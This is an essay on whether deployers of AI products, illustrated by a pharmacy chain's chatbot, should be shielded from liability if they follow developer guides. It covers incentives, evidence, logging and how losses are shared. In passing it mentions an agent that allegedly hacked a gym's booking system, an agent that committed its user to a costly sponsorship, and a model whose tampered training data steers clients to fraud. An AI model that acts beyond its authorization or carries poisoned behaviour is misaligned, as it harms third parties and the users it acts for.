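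An Oregon study examined what a safe harbor would have changed in 907 closed malpractice claims. Defendants would have fared better in fewer than 1 percent of them. Guidelines existed for only about 15 percent of the situations, and doctors who had followed one usually won anyway. But where a guideline applied, doctors had followed it only half the time, and better compliance might have prevented the injury in about 4.5 percent of all the claims. That supports the hope that standards can improve care, though the study could not show whether legal protection would lead more doctors to follow them.

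Research on broader changes in malpractice law also offers some support for a shield. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, used hospital discharge records to study states that had changed the standard of care for doctors. They found evidence that treatment may improve when the legal standard rises, but no evidence that it gets worse when the standard falls or when states cap damages for pain and suffering. However, doctors have professional training, licenses to protect and patients in front of them. A retailer that installs a chatbot may have weaker reasons to stay careful when its liability falls.

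Small aircraft provide evidence in the other direction. In 1994 Congress exempted manufacturers from product liability claims over small planes once the planes were 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent when planes reached that age and their owners and pilots could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer. Tabarrok explains in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the manufacturers had built these planes long before and no longer controlled them, so the study could isolate how owners and pilots responded.

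Plane owners and pilots flew somewhat less, retired older planes, took fewer night flights, wore seat belts more and filed more flight plans, according to a passage from Tabarrok quoted by Mother Jones (2013). Only the owner could decide to retire an old plane, although a manufacturer could recommend seat belts in a manual.

The pilots were already risking their lives, yet they became more careful when they stood to bear more of the financial loss. A pharmacy chain faces no physical danger from a wrong dose, so liability probably accounts for more of its motivation to be careful. The comparison isn't exact, because Congress removed the manufacturer's liability and left users with more of the loss, whereas a safe harbor would remove the deployer's liability and leave the loss with its customers or the developer.

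## Would the shield make developers write better documentation?

A shield for deployers would probably improve the documentation only if the developer had to pay for the residual harm, meaning the harm that still occurs when the deployer has taken every documented precaution. If the law excused the deployer and nobody else had to pay, developers would have a commercial reason to make their guides easy to follow, but no liability reason to make them good. However, a developer that had to pay for residual harm could reduce its liability by asking deployers to take excessive precautions.

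### Adding the developer to the pharmacy's bill

In the earlier figures, the shielded chain paid $150,000 a year for the pharmacist's review in the guide, leaving $400,000 of harm. It skipped the undocumented weekly test of store-brand cold remedies, which would have cost $50,000 and prevented another $200,000 of harm.

Suppose the developer could discover the problem by asking pharmacies what they sell and testing the model on those products. Doing this and writing the check into the guide would cost $30,000. If the developer is liable for the residual harm, the new instruction cuts its liability from $400,000 to $200,000, so it will spend the $30,000. The chain will carry out the check because it must follow the whole guide to keep its protection. Its precautions then cost $200,000, compared with the $400,000 it would pay in precautions and damages without the shield.

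| Who pays for the remaining harm | Chain's precautions | Developer's documentation | Remaining harm | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chain, which has no shield and already knows of the check | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| The developer | $200,000 | $30,000 | $200,000 | $430,000 |
| Nobody, so customers bear it | $150,000 | $0 | $400,000 | $550,000 |

Society does slightly better if the chain is liable and already knows of the check. But many chains won't know of it, and the developer can tell all of them at once. If ten chains each spent $20,000 searching their own complaints, the total would be $200,000, and about half the chains would find nothing. The developer would spend $30,000 and inform all ten.

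Most of this improvement comes from the developer's liability, which a legislature could impose without shielding the chain. The shield itself adds a reason for deployers to read the guide, follow it, and prefer a supplier whose guide is clear, since they can't count on protection unless they know what they must do to qualify.

The developer's incentive to document the check, like the chain's incentive to run it, is weaker if few people sue. If only one injured customer in ten sues, the check saves the developer $20,000, so it won't spend $30,000 to document it. With ten similar chains as customers, the developer would save $200,000, and the check would be worth documenting again. Developers would therefore tend to write better instructions for common uses than for rare ones.

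The figures also depend on the developer paying whether or not it was careless. If the developer is liable only for negligence, the injured customer has to show what it should have done differently. She may never learn about the store-brand problem if the developer never looked for it.

### Asking the deployer for too much

Suppose the developer adds one more instruction, that a pharmacist must review every conversation, including the ones about opening hours. The extra reviews would cost the chain $500,000 a year and prevent $150,000 of harm. Following the whole guide would then cost $700,000. Without the shield, the chain would still pay only $400,000, so it gives up the shield, skips the extra reviews and becomes liable again. Adding the instruction therefore spares the developer $200,000 of liability.

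The total social cost stays at $430,000 because the chain still takes the two sensible precautions, but the shield no longer protects the chain. A chain too nervous to go without protection might comply anyway, which would raise the total to $780,000.

A less extreme instruction can waste more money, because deployers will follow it. Suppose the developer asks for a daily written report on the assistant's answers, which costs the chain $180,000 and prevents $60,000 of harm. Compliance now costs $380,000, just under the $400,000 the chain would pay without the shield, so the chain writes the reports. The developer's liability falls by $60,000, and society is $120,000 worse off.

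An instruction to review everything also exposes the reviewer to liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* criticizes current liability rules for exposing the human supervisor who approves the last step but not the designer of the component that caused the error. A pharmacist who must approve hundreds of conversations a day will miss some errors, and the developer could then argue that the chain had not followed the guide.

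Informed buyers would solve only part of this problem. If the developer includes its expected liability in its prices, a chain that adds up all its costs will avoid the supplier that demands daily reports, because a rival without that demand could offer the same protection for $120,000 less. Competition is less likely to remove the instruction to review every conversation. A rival with a more reasonable guide would save the chain $200,000 in damages, but it would take on that liability itself and have to charge for it, so it would have an advantage only if it could bear or insure the risk more cheaply than the chain. A pharmacy with two branches is unlikely to calculate these costs.

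### Risks the developer never investigates

A developer can't document a danger it hasn't found, and it may prefer not to look. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model firms that don't yet know how much harm their products will cause but can pay to find out. Buyers can see what a firm publishes, but if it publishes nothing, they can't tell whether it has bad results or no results.

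In the model, when firms face no liability and disclosure is voluntary, they publish good test results and withhold bad ones. Some firms haven't tested their products, so buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has bad results or none. If everyone knew that every firm had tested, the safest of the silent firms would publish to escape suspicion, then the next safest, until almost all had published. Buyers of AI agents face the same ambiguity, since most developers in the 2025 AI Agent Index had published no results of internal safety tests.

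A law that makes firms publish everything they learn ends this concealment, but it also gives them less reason to test, because they can no longer hide bad results. Polinsky and Shavell show that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure could be better for society. Buyers learn everything firms know when disclosure is compulsory, but firms gather more information when it is voluntary, though they publish only the favorable results.

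Even when disclosure is compulsory, firms will usually test too little because they can't capture all the benefit to buyers. In a version of the model where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm gains exactly half of what society gains from the information. If tests on painkiller questions were worth $100,000 to society, such a firm would pay no more than $50,000 for them.

Negligence liability doesn't change these results in the model, because firms take the legally required care and then owe nothing for any remaining harm. Under strict liability, buyers receive compensation whatever the firm discloses, so hiding a risk no longer helps sell the product.

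Polinsky and Shavell come closest to discussing a safe harbor at the end of the paper, where they consider users who can take their own precautions and lose their compensation if they don't. A deployer that loses its shield by ignoring the guide is in much the same position. A strictly liable firm then has a motive to publish even bad news, because well-informed users have fewer accidents for which it must pay. It also has a reason not to demand useless precautions, which make the product less attractive to buyers. The model therefore suggests that a shield could work well alongside strict liability for the developer, but gives little reason to expect the same alongside negligence or immunity.

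This theoretical result assumes that buyers draw correct conclusions from silence and that courts always set the right standard of care. Real buyers seem to do worse. Alan Mathios (2000), whom Polinsky and Shavell cite, studied salad dressings before and after American law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, the low-fat dressings had labels and most of the fattier ones did not. Once every bottle had to have one, the fattiest dressings lost market share, which suggests that shoppers had not fully understood what the missing labels meant. A pharmacy choosing between AI models has more at stake than a shopper choosing a dressing, but the information is much harder to interpret.

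Update duties only partly address the problem. The RISE Act's deadline for documenting a new failure, for example, runs from its discovery, so a developer that runs few tests will seldom face it. Legislators could require particular tests instead. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would clearly be best if a government could regulate testing perfectly, but they point out that actual requirements tend to be narrow. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. A rule requiring dose tests on a list of well-known medicines could similarly miss store brands.

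### Narrow uses, vague terms and easy guides

A developer can also limit its liability by describing the intended use narrowly. It might sell its model to pharmacies while stating in its documents that nobody should use it for questions about medicines. Under Colorado's new act, a narrow description helps the developer as long as its marketing is equally narrow.

Failure-to-warn claims create the opposite incentive, because a seller generally has to consider a product's foreseeable uses as well as its intended ones. A developer with hundreds of pharmacy customers could hardly call questions about painkillers unforeseeable. Warranty claims help too. If a salesperson demonstrated the assistant by asking it about doses, the pharmacy could argue that the demonstration was an express promise, and American sales law gives little effect to a disclaimer that contradicts one. Buyers who read the restriction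 before signing would also look for another supplier.

Vague terms also help a developer blame the deployer. If the developer's guide asks for "appropriate human oversight", it can argue after any accident that the oversight was not appropriate, much as Olympus blamed the Seattle hospital. A precise instruction is riskier to write because it can turn out to be wrong. If the developer tells pharmacies to review every answer that contains a number, and the assistant says "double the usual amount", the instruction clearly failed to cover that answer.

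The shield should improve documentation a little, since deployers would have more reason to insist on terms they can follow. Courts could add to the pressure, because they often read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it and might treat an unclear guide the same way. An instruction too vague to act on may also be inadequate in a failure-to-warn claim.

The developer may also be tempted to do the opposite and make the guide too easy. Suppose it removes the pharmacist's review from the original guide. The chain saves $150,000 a year, but its customers suffer another $600,000 of harm. If neither company has to pay for that harm, the developer could charge up to $150,000 more for the assistant, and both companies could profit from the change. A fully liable developer would lose far more than it gained.

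But a liable developer may be too poor to pay. A start-up with $300,000 loses everything whether the harm is $400,000 or $1,000,000, so it may as well offer the lenient guide and win the customer. Outside reviewers could catch the lenient guide, because any pharmacist who read it would see that the review was missing. They would be much less likely to notice that the developer had never tested for the store-brand problem.

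### Seventy side effects on a label

Failure-to-warn claims are a poor remedy for guides that contain too many warnings, because they mostly punish sellers for leaving something out. Drug labels show how long lists of warnings can get. Psychiatric News' *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload* describes a study in which Jon Duke and colleagues used software to extract 534,125 side-effect entries from 5,602 American drug labels. The median label listed 49 different side effects, the average was almost 70, and one label listed 525.

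Duke told Live Science, in *Average Drug Label Lists Whopping 70 Side Effects*, that much of this had less to do with the drugs' toxicity than with protecting manufacturers from lawsuits. Duke also said that long lists could overwhelm doctors choosing between drugs. The study counted side effects, so it doesn't prove why manufacturers listed them. Duke's explanation is plausible, since an extra line costs the manufacturer almost nothing and may defeat a claim years later, though some drugs do cause many problems.

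Excessive warnings would do more damage in a safe harbor. A doctor can skim a long list of warnings and still practice good medicine. But if every item in an AI guide became a condition of protection, the pharmacy could lose its shield by overlooking one, even if it had nothing to do with the accident. In such a long list, few people might notice the warning about medicines that contain the same drug.

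Courts can find a warning inadequate because the seller buried it, but an outside reviewer with the power to remove material is a more promising remedy. Psychiatric News reports that Duke hoped the FDA would require manufacturers to keep reassessing the evidence for side effects with no clear causal link to the drug. In a commentary on the study, Christine Cheng and Joseph Guglielmo called for ranking the warnings on labels by priority, according to a summary by the UCSF School of Pharmacy.

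The FDA was overseeing these labels while the lists grew. A reviewer who checks only for missing warnings will make a guide longer, and a regulator may share the developer's fear of being blamed for an omission. To keep a guide usable, the reviewer would have to check whether each instruction prevents enough harm to justify its burden. Given the pharmacy figures, the reviewer would keep the weekly check and remove the daily report.

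### How a published rule becomes evidence

A developer that publishes detailed rules also gives future claimants evidence. The clearest example so far is *Raine v. OpenAI*, a wrongful death case in California. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI supplied ChatGPT directly to the public, so there was no separate deployer to shield.

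In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines rely heavily on changes to OpenAI's published rules. They quote July 2022 guidelines under which the assistant was to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the first Model Spec. Under the Spec, the assistant was to let people with mental health problems feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources where applicable, but it "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, two months before Adam's death, OpenAI published a revision that left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

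The Raines use this history in two of their claims. For the design claim, they argue that the old refusal rule proves a safer design was possible, and that OpenAI knew how to enforce such a rule because it still required refusals for copyrighted material. For the failure-to-warn claim, they argue that OpenAI knew it had twice weakened its safeguards and should have warned the public about the danger. They also allege that the Spec contradicted itself, since it required the model to refuse requests about self-harm while assuming that users had good intentions.

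The Raines make similar use of a later system card. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a test of self-harm instructions that used single questions. In the GPT-5 system card, published after Adam's death, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 73.5 percent on tests with several rounds of conversation. OpenAI had improved its tests and published an unflattering result, and the Raines cite the difference between the two scores as evidence that it had not tested GPT-4o properly.

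These are allegations, and some of the readings are disputable. The 2022 passage covers requests for certain kinds of content, so it may not have required the assistant to refuse every conversation about suicide. Both later versions also instructed the model not to encourage self-harm, as TIME reports for the 2024 text and the complaint acknowledges for the 2025 one. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025 and blamed misuse of ChatGPT, citing its terms of use. A developer's documents can therefore be evidence for the developer as well as against it.

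The case is still at an early stage. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees them, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1 there were 33 suits. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on whether the changes to the Spec support the Raines' claims.

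Even without a ruling, a cautious lawyer at an AI company could draw unhelpful lessons from the complaint. Publishing a firm rule is dangerous if the company may later want to relax it, because the old version will show that a stricter design was feasible. A general appeal to good judgment gives plaintiffs less to quote. A test that reveals a weakness in a model already on sale may end up in a lawsuit. A safe harbor would add to these worries, since deployers would also rely on the documents.

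Secrecy is also risky, though. The California rule that the Raines cite requires a manufacturer to warn of dangers that were known or knowable when it sold the product, so a developer can't escape liability just by leaving a danger out of its documentation. Claimants can also demand internal documents, such as Olympus's emails about the missing brush. A developer that documented a weakness promptly would at least have a warning to show the jury.

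The rules of evidence matter most when a developer is deciding whether to correct its guide. Suppose a customer is poisoned in April and the developer adds the store-brand check in June. In federal court, the customer generally could not use the June version to prove that the April one was inadequate, because the rules exclude evidence of later safety improvements to avoid discouraging companies from making them. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of this protection does not apply to strict liability claims. A developer facing such a claim in California has some reason to delay the correction, and a fixed deadline for updates would make delay harder.

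## Can anyone establish that the deployer complied?

The pharmacy chain could probably prove its own actions if it had kept good records. It would have more trouble proving which model answered the customer, and both sides would struggle to show what would have happened if the chain had acted differently. Under a safe harbor, this missing evidence could decide the case, because the chain would need to supply it to be protected.

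### The pharmacy case at trial

Suppose the customer asked about her painkiller on March 3 and the case comes to trial two years later. The court would need to know six things:

| Question | Main evidence | Who holds it | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model version answered? | Version identifier in the log | The chain has the identifier, the developer has the model | The developer updates or retires the model |
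| Which documents were in force? | Dated copies of the guide and policies | The developer, and the chain if it saved them | The developer edits a web page |
| How had the chain set up the assistant? | Hidden instructions and settings | The chain | Staff overwrite the old version |
| Which tools and data did it use? | The drug leaflets as they stood that day | The chain and its suppliers | Someone updates the leaflets |
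| Who was overseeing it? | Staff rota, records of reviews | The chain | Nobody wrote it down |
| Did any departure from the guide cause the harm? | The full conversation, repeat tests, the developer's own test results | The chain and the developer | Any of the above |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence about an AI accident by how quickly it is lost. The full text that the model received, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents, is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logs it. The trained model and its training data last much longer, but usually only the developer has them. A deployer therefore often can't get the evidence that would best explain an accident.

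They illustrate this with an invented financial firm whose assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The developer can link the behavior with high confidence to tampered training examples. The firm has only its logs and documents, which show that its own policy checks ran as configured. A regulator investigating from outside learns the least, partly because the developer has since updated the model. An injured client's expert would start in roughly the same position as the regulator.

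### A new model under an old name

The chain's assistant runs on a model that the developer hosts and can change at any time. The developer might retrain the model, adjust a safety filter or send some questions to a different model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer access to their own models. All nine used versioned names, but only five documented a way for customers to stay on one fixed version. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" across several versions of the underlying model. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model being served was the one described in the company's safety documents.

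A log showing the right version name is therefore good evidence but not proof. Outsiders can sometimes detect a change. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent short requests every hour to 189 hosted models and tracked the probabilities that each model assigned to possible next words. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models whose weights anyone can download. The method would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices. But it works only where the host reveals those probabilities, and it can't show whether a change affected answers about painkillers.

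The documents change too. Suppose the developer added the store-brand check to its guide on March 1, and the chain first saw the new version on March 8. Judging the chain by the new guide would punish it for missing a two-day-old instruction, but using the guide in force at launch would let it ignore every later warning. A one-year grace period like Ohio's would be far too long for a warning about dangerous doses.

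### Asking the question again

Asking the assistant the customer's question again may not produce the same answer, because models usually pick each word partly at random. Chauvin and colleagues explain that even with that randomness turned off, the underlying probabilities can shift with the other requests a server is processing and the chips it uses.

Repeated trials can still help. Suppose the guide required an instruction to add up medicines containing the same drug, and the chain left it out. An expert asks the question many times and gets a wrong dose in 4 percent of answers without the instruction and 1 percent with it. If the instruction never causes errors of its own, it would have prevented three of every four wrong answers. The chance that its absence caused this customer's injury is then about 75 percent, enough for a civil court that applies a more-likely-than-not standard. If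 the rates were 1.5 and 1 percent, the chance would be only a third, and the customer would fail to prove the link.

The expert would need several hundred trials of each setup to trust those rates, and would also need the model that ran on March 3. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed audit system for groups of AI agents and robots, has the same limit. It can replay an incident exactly only if every component is fixed, and for hosted models it offers statistical evidence instead. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) adds that even a complete record of the inputs can't guarantee a single explanation of what an agent did. Tort law can accommodate that uncertainty, since it doesn't require certainty about causes in other cases either.

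### Configuration or substantial modification?

The chain is clearly just configuring the product if it connects its leaflets to the assistant and limits the assistant to health questions, as the guide suggests. If the developer offers a model only for finding leaflets, and the chain breaks the developer's written terms by training it on patient records to set individual doses, the chain has clearly made a substantial modification.

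Now suppose the guide allows fine-tuning (further training on the deployer's own examples) "for style". The chain fine-tunes the model on 5,000 old customer-service chats to make it friendlier. Its staff rarely mentioned maximum doses in those chats, and afterwards the assistant rarely mentions them either. The chain and the customer would disagree about whether the fine-tuning changed only the tone or removed a safety feature.

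The U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act would favor the chain if the permission covered what the chain did. But the bill defines a product's design to include fine-tuning, so without permission the customer would have a good argument that the chain had changed the design. Under the European Union's product liability directive, the answer could depend on whether the manufacturer foresaw the change in its initial risk assessment, which the chain has probably never seen.

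The chain could protect itself by asking the model the same set of dose questions before and after fine-tuning. Unchanged results would be strong evidence in its defense. If warnings had become much rarer, the chain could hardly claim that only the model's style had changed, and it would have a reason not to launch the new version.

### When a breach made no difference

Suppose the guide says to put the notice that customers are talking to a machine above the chat window, but the chain puts it below, and the customer reads it anyway. If any departure from the guide forfeits protection, the chain loses its protection because of where it put the notice.

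That rule is easy to apply because the court doesn't have to determine what would have happened otherwise. It also gives deployers a reason to take every instruction seriously. Losing the shield doesn't make the chain liable, since the customer would still have to prove negligence. But if a guide has 40 instructions and a careful chain has a 98 percent chance of following each one on a given day, the chain would comply fully on only 45 percent of days (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). Businesses would have little reason to rely on the shield if it failed that often.

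The alternative is to remove protection only if the departure contributed to the harm. The AI LEAD Act takes this approach to misuse, which must be the proximate cause of the injury, but not to substantial modification. A chain that had substantially modified the assistant's booking feature might therefore be liable as a developer for a defect in the assistant's dose advice. Under the European directive, by contrast, a business that modifies a product escapes liability if it proves that the defect was in a part the modification didn't affect.

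A causal test is harder to apply to oversight. Suppose the guide called for a pharmacist to check a random one in 20 answers, and the chain checked none. The pharmacist would have had only a 5 percent chance of checking this customer's answer, so the breach looks harmless if the court considers that answer alone. But if the assistant had already made the same mistake 60 times, the checks would have had about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those answers (1 − 0.95^60). If the pharmacist recognized the mistake, the chain could have stopped the assistant before March 3. The court would therefore need the logs of those earlier conversations as well as hers to decide whether the breach mattered.

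Either of two failures can also be enough to cause the harm on its own. If the leaflet gave the wrong limit, and the model would have made a dangerous mistake even with the right one, each company could say that the customer would have been hurt anyway. Du and Chen's system gives each failure a responsibility score of one half instead of clearing both. It also reports breach and causation separately, so it can show that someone broke a rule without affecting the outcome. A safe harbor would handle these cases better if it depended on whether a breach "contributed" to the harm, rather than on whether the harm would have happened without the breach.

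The causal test seems fairer to small pharmacies, which will miss an instruction sooner or later, but it has a serious gap. A missing log doesn't directly injure anyone, so a chain that deleted its records could argue that this breach did no harm, and the deletion would make the argument hard to refute.

### Who should have to prove it?

The chain should have to prove that it followed the guide, because it is claiming the protection and it holds the settings, logs and staff records. The customer may have only a screenshot. If the evidence shows that the chain departed from the guide, the chain should also have to show that the departure made no difference.

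The chain can't always show that it complied without the developer's help. The developer knows from its own tests how often that version of the model got doses wrong, and it may have the only surviving copy. It may also want to blame the chain, as Olympus blamed the Seattle hospital. A court should therefore be able to order the developer to produce its test results, and to draw conclusions against it if it refuses. The ruling that let Workday withhold its bias tests suggests that American claimants can't count on getting access.

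*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a similar approach to logs. If records are missing or selective, the court could draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging, or require that party to disprove the claim. In the pharmacy case, the court would presume a breach if the chain had switched logging off. If the developer's product had never recorded the hidden instructions it added, the court should apply the presumption against the developer.

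In Europe, the product liability directive requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant fails to do so, the court must presume the product was defective. But the duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, which may not include a log it deleted long ago. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk systems could run out long before then. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that developers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so the description of the system could outlast the record of what it did. The Act also sets no minimum contents for the logs, except those of remote biometric identification systems.

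### Several models, several rulebooks

Suppose the chain replaces its assistant with an agent that runs on one developer's model and passes customers' drug questions to a second company's agent, which runs on a third company's model. The first developer's guide requires removing personal details before sending anything to an outside service. The second company's guide requires always supplying the customer's age and full list of medicines. The chain can't follow both, so it could never qualify for protection if any departure forfeits it.

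The agent may also choose its helpers while it is working. Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, notes that a deployer may not know which other agents acted on its behalf. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records one agent's request to an outside service but not which other agent started the task.

Finding the cause of a failure is difficult even with logs. Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and tested automated ways of finding the cause. Their best method identified the responsible agent 53.5 percent of the time and the decisive step only 14.2 percent of the time, according to *Audit Without Verification* (2026). Du and Chen reduced the error on math problems to roughly a third of a standard method's, but their system requires every agent to sign its messages and record them in a shared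 log.

Experts may also disagree about what counts as the cause. Mahale simulated a simple sequence in which one step retrieved information and a later step usually acted on it. One method identified the last point at which a change would still have altered the outcome, which was the later step in all 60 runs. Another identified the step whose own action made the most difference, which was the retrieval in 52 of the 60. Mahale considers both answers defensible. In the pharmacy case, the retrieval might be the chain's leaflet search and the later step the developer's model, so the choice of method could determine which company is blamed.

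Srinivasan would require a record at every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what it received and produced, and who built it. One of her options for dividing liability is a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. The customer would then know which developer to pursue first, though the presumption could be hard on a developer whose agent had passed the question on correctly.

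Simpler disputes require less evidence. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship that cost 24,000 Swiss francs. A log of his instructions, the agent's messages and any request for approval would be strong evidence of whether he had authorized the payment.

### Records worth keeping

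A deployer can make most of these questions easier to answer before anything goes wrong. The chain could use a fixed model version where the developer offers one, and save a dated copy of every document it relies on. Each log entry should include the version name, the hidden instructions the chain wrote, the leaflets retrieved and the model's answer. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends linking technical changes to the approvals and exceptions behind them, which would show who decided to drop an instruction and why.

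If the chain stays on a fixed version, it may miss a correction the developer has made in a newer one. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) suggests that deployers write down how the model must behave, test the riskiest areas separately, and block an update that fails. The pharmacy could, for example, test each update on 200 dose questions whose answers a pharmacist has approved. The saved results would also show a court what the chain knew on the day it switched versions.

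The developer would have to keep old versions of its documents online and retain retired models for as long as people can sue over them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an answer and the exact model and settings that produced it. Without that link, the deployer can prove only which version it requested.

Full logs also create a privacy risk, since they would hold years of customers' questions about their health. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that the trade-off between useful evidence and data protection still needs research. The chain could reasonably keep conversations about doses until the deadline for lawsuits has passed, tightly limit who may read them, and delete conversations about opening hours much sooner.

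## Who pays the injured person if the deployer is immune?

If the pharmacy chain is immune, the customer in the painkiller case has to collect from the developer or, if that fails, bear the loss herself. Her health insurer may pay the hospital, but health insurers usually try to recover such costs from whoever caused the injury. The chain's immunity would probably block the insurer's claim against it too.

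### When the developer can't pay or owes nothing

The developer may be abroad. The AI LEAD Act would bar a foreign developer from deploying its systems in the United States unless it appointed a U.S. agent, and the attorney general would keep a public register of these agents, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The customer would then know where to send her claim, but if the developer kept its money overseas, she would still need a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

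Other developers run out of money. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that Character.AI, a chatbot company that several families had sued over harm to teenagers, had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October 2026. Bankruptcy in the United States generally halts lawsuits against the company. Injured people then wait to be paid alongside its other unsecured creditors, unless liability insurance covers their claims.

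Sometimes the injured person can't tell whose model was involved. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. The person who lost the spot would notice only a missing booking, and would probably need help from the gym or the agent's user to find the developer.

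If the chain had built its assistant on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it might have no contract with the publisher, which could be a few volunteers with no assets. The European product liability directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the business that builds such software into a product may be the only one the customer can sue. The Future of Life Institute's template bill would treat a company that released a powerful model's weights as a manufacturer, so the customer could sue that company too. But Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development.

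The hardest case is one in which the developer did nothing wrong. Suppose the chain's staff had heard three complaints about wrong totals and told nobody, and the developer couldn't have known about the problem. The guide didn't mention complaints, so the chain complied with it and is immune. In a negligence claim, the developer isn't liable either. The AI LEAD Act's stand-in rule wouldn't help, because it can make a deployer answer for a developer that is insolvent or unreachable, and this developer is solvent and in court.

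### Dividing a $500,000 loss

Suppose a jury values the customer's loss at $500,000 and puts 50 percent of the fault on the developer, 40 percent on the chain and 10 percent on the customer, who ignored the warning on the packet. In most states her own fault would reduce her recovery by 10 percent, to $450,000.

Under proportionate liability, each company owes only its own share of the $450,000. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the whole amount from either company. The company that pays can then claim contribution, which is reimbursement for the other company's share.

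| Rule | She collects if the developer can pay | She collects if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, joint and several liability | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| No shield, proportionate liability | $450,000 | $200,000 |
| Shield, and nobody takes over the chain's share | $250,000 | $0 |
| Shield, and the court redistributes the chain's share | About $417,000 | $0 |
| Shield, and the developer covers the chain's share | $450,000 | $0 |

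States already have rules for who covers the share of a defendant who can't pay, and some extend them to a defendant who is immune. Nguyen and colleagues found that American law usually divides that share among everyone else in proportion to their fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a California court divided an insolvent defendant's share this way, so two other defendants with 10 and 40 percent of the fault became liable for 20 and 80 percent of the damages. Illinois divides an immune defendant's share the same way.

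Utah redistributes an immune party's share of the fault only if it is below 40 percent. If the jury assigned 39 percent of the fault to the chain and 51 percent to the developer, the developer would owe about $418,000. If the shares were 40 and 50 percent, it would owe $250,000. A safe harbor that didn't address how to treat the immune party's share would give the same customer very different amounts in different states.

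If the developer had to cover the chain's share, it would normally seek $200,000 in contribution from the chain. But courts generally allow contribution only from someone who was liable to the injured person, and the chain was not. The developer would have to absorb the cost or charge its customers more.

### How a contract can undo the shield

The developer and the chain can also shift the loss between themselves by contract. Suppose there is no shield, and the chain pays the full $450,000 and asks the developer for its $250,000 share. If their contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, say $60,000, the chain recovers only that amount and bears the remaining $390,000, even though it was 40 percent at fault.

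A safe harbor doesn't necessarily protect the chain from its own contract. Suppose the chain had promised to indemnify the developer, meaning to cover its losses, for any claim about the assistant. If the customer collects $450,000 from the developer, the developer can demand that amount from the chain. The safe harbor would have barred the customer's tort claim against the chain, but the developer's claim arises from the contract.

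A legislature would have to void such promises to indemnify, as Colorado has done for some discrimination claims and the Future of Life Institute proposes to do more widely. It would have to address liability caps separately, because a cap limits what the developer owes other companies in the supply chain and isn't a promise to indemnify anyone. The Institute's bill also voids terms that "waive, limit, or predetermine the forum or governing law" for claims under the bill. That wording might void a cap on contribution, or it might only stop developers from choosing a favorable court.

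Buyers can try to negotiate. NSO, which sells malpractice insurance to nurses, hosts slides that advise health care buyers to bargain for indemnification, a requirement that the developer carry adequate insurance, and an exemption from the developer's disclaimers. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes this as a buyer's market. Vendors may still resist broad indemnities, according to *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. A pharmacy with two branches has little leverage. An opinion column on the medical site KevinMD (2026) complains that some vendors' terms put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's license.

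### The argument over who should pay

By the autumn of 2026, politicians in both parties were saying that AI developers should pay for the harm they cause, but few had said whether deployers should no longer have to pay.

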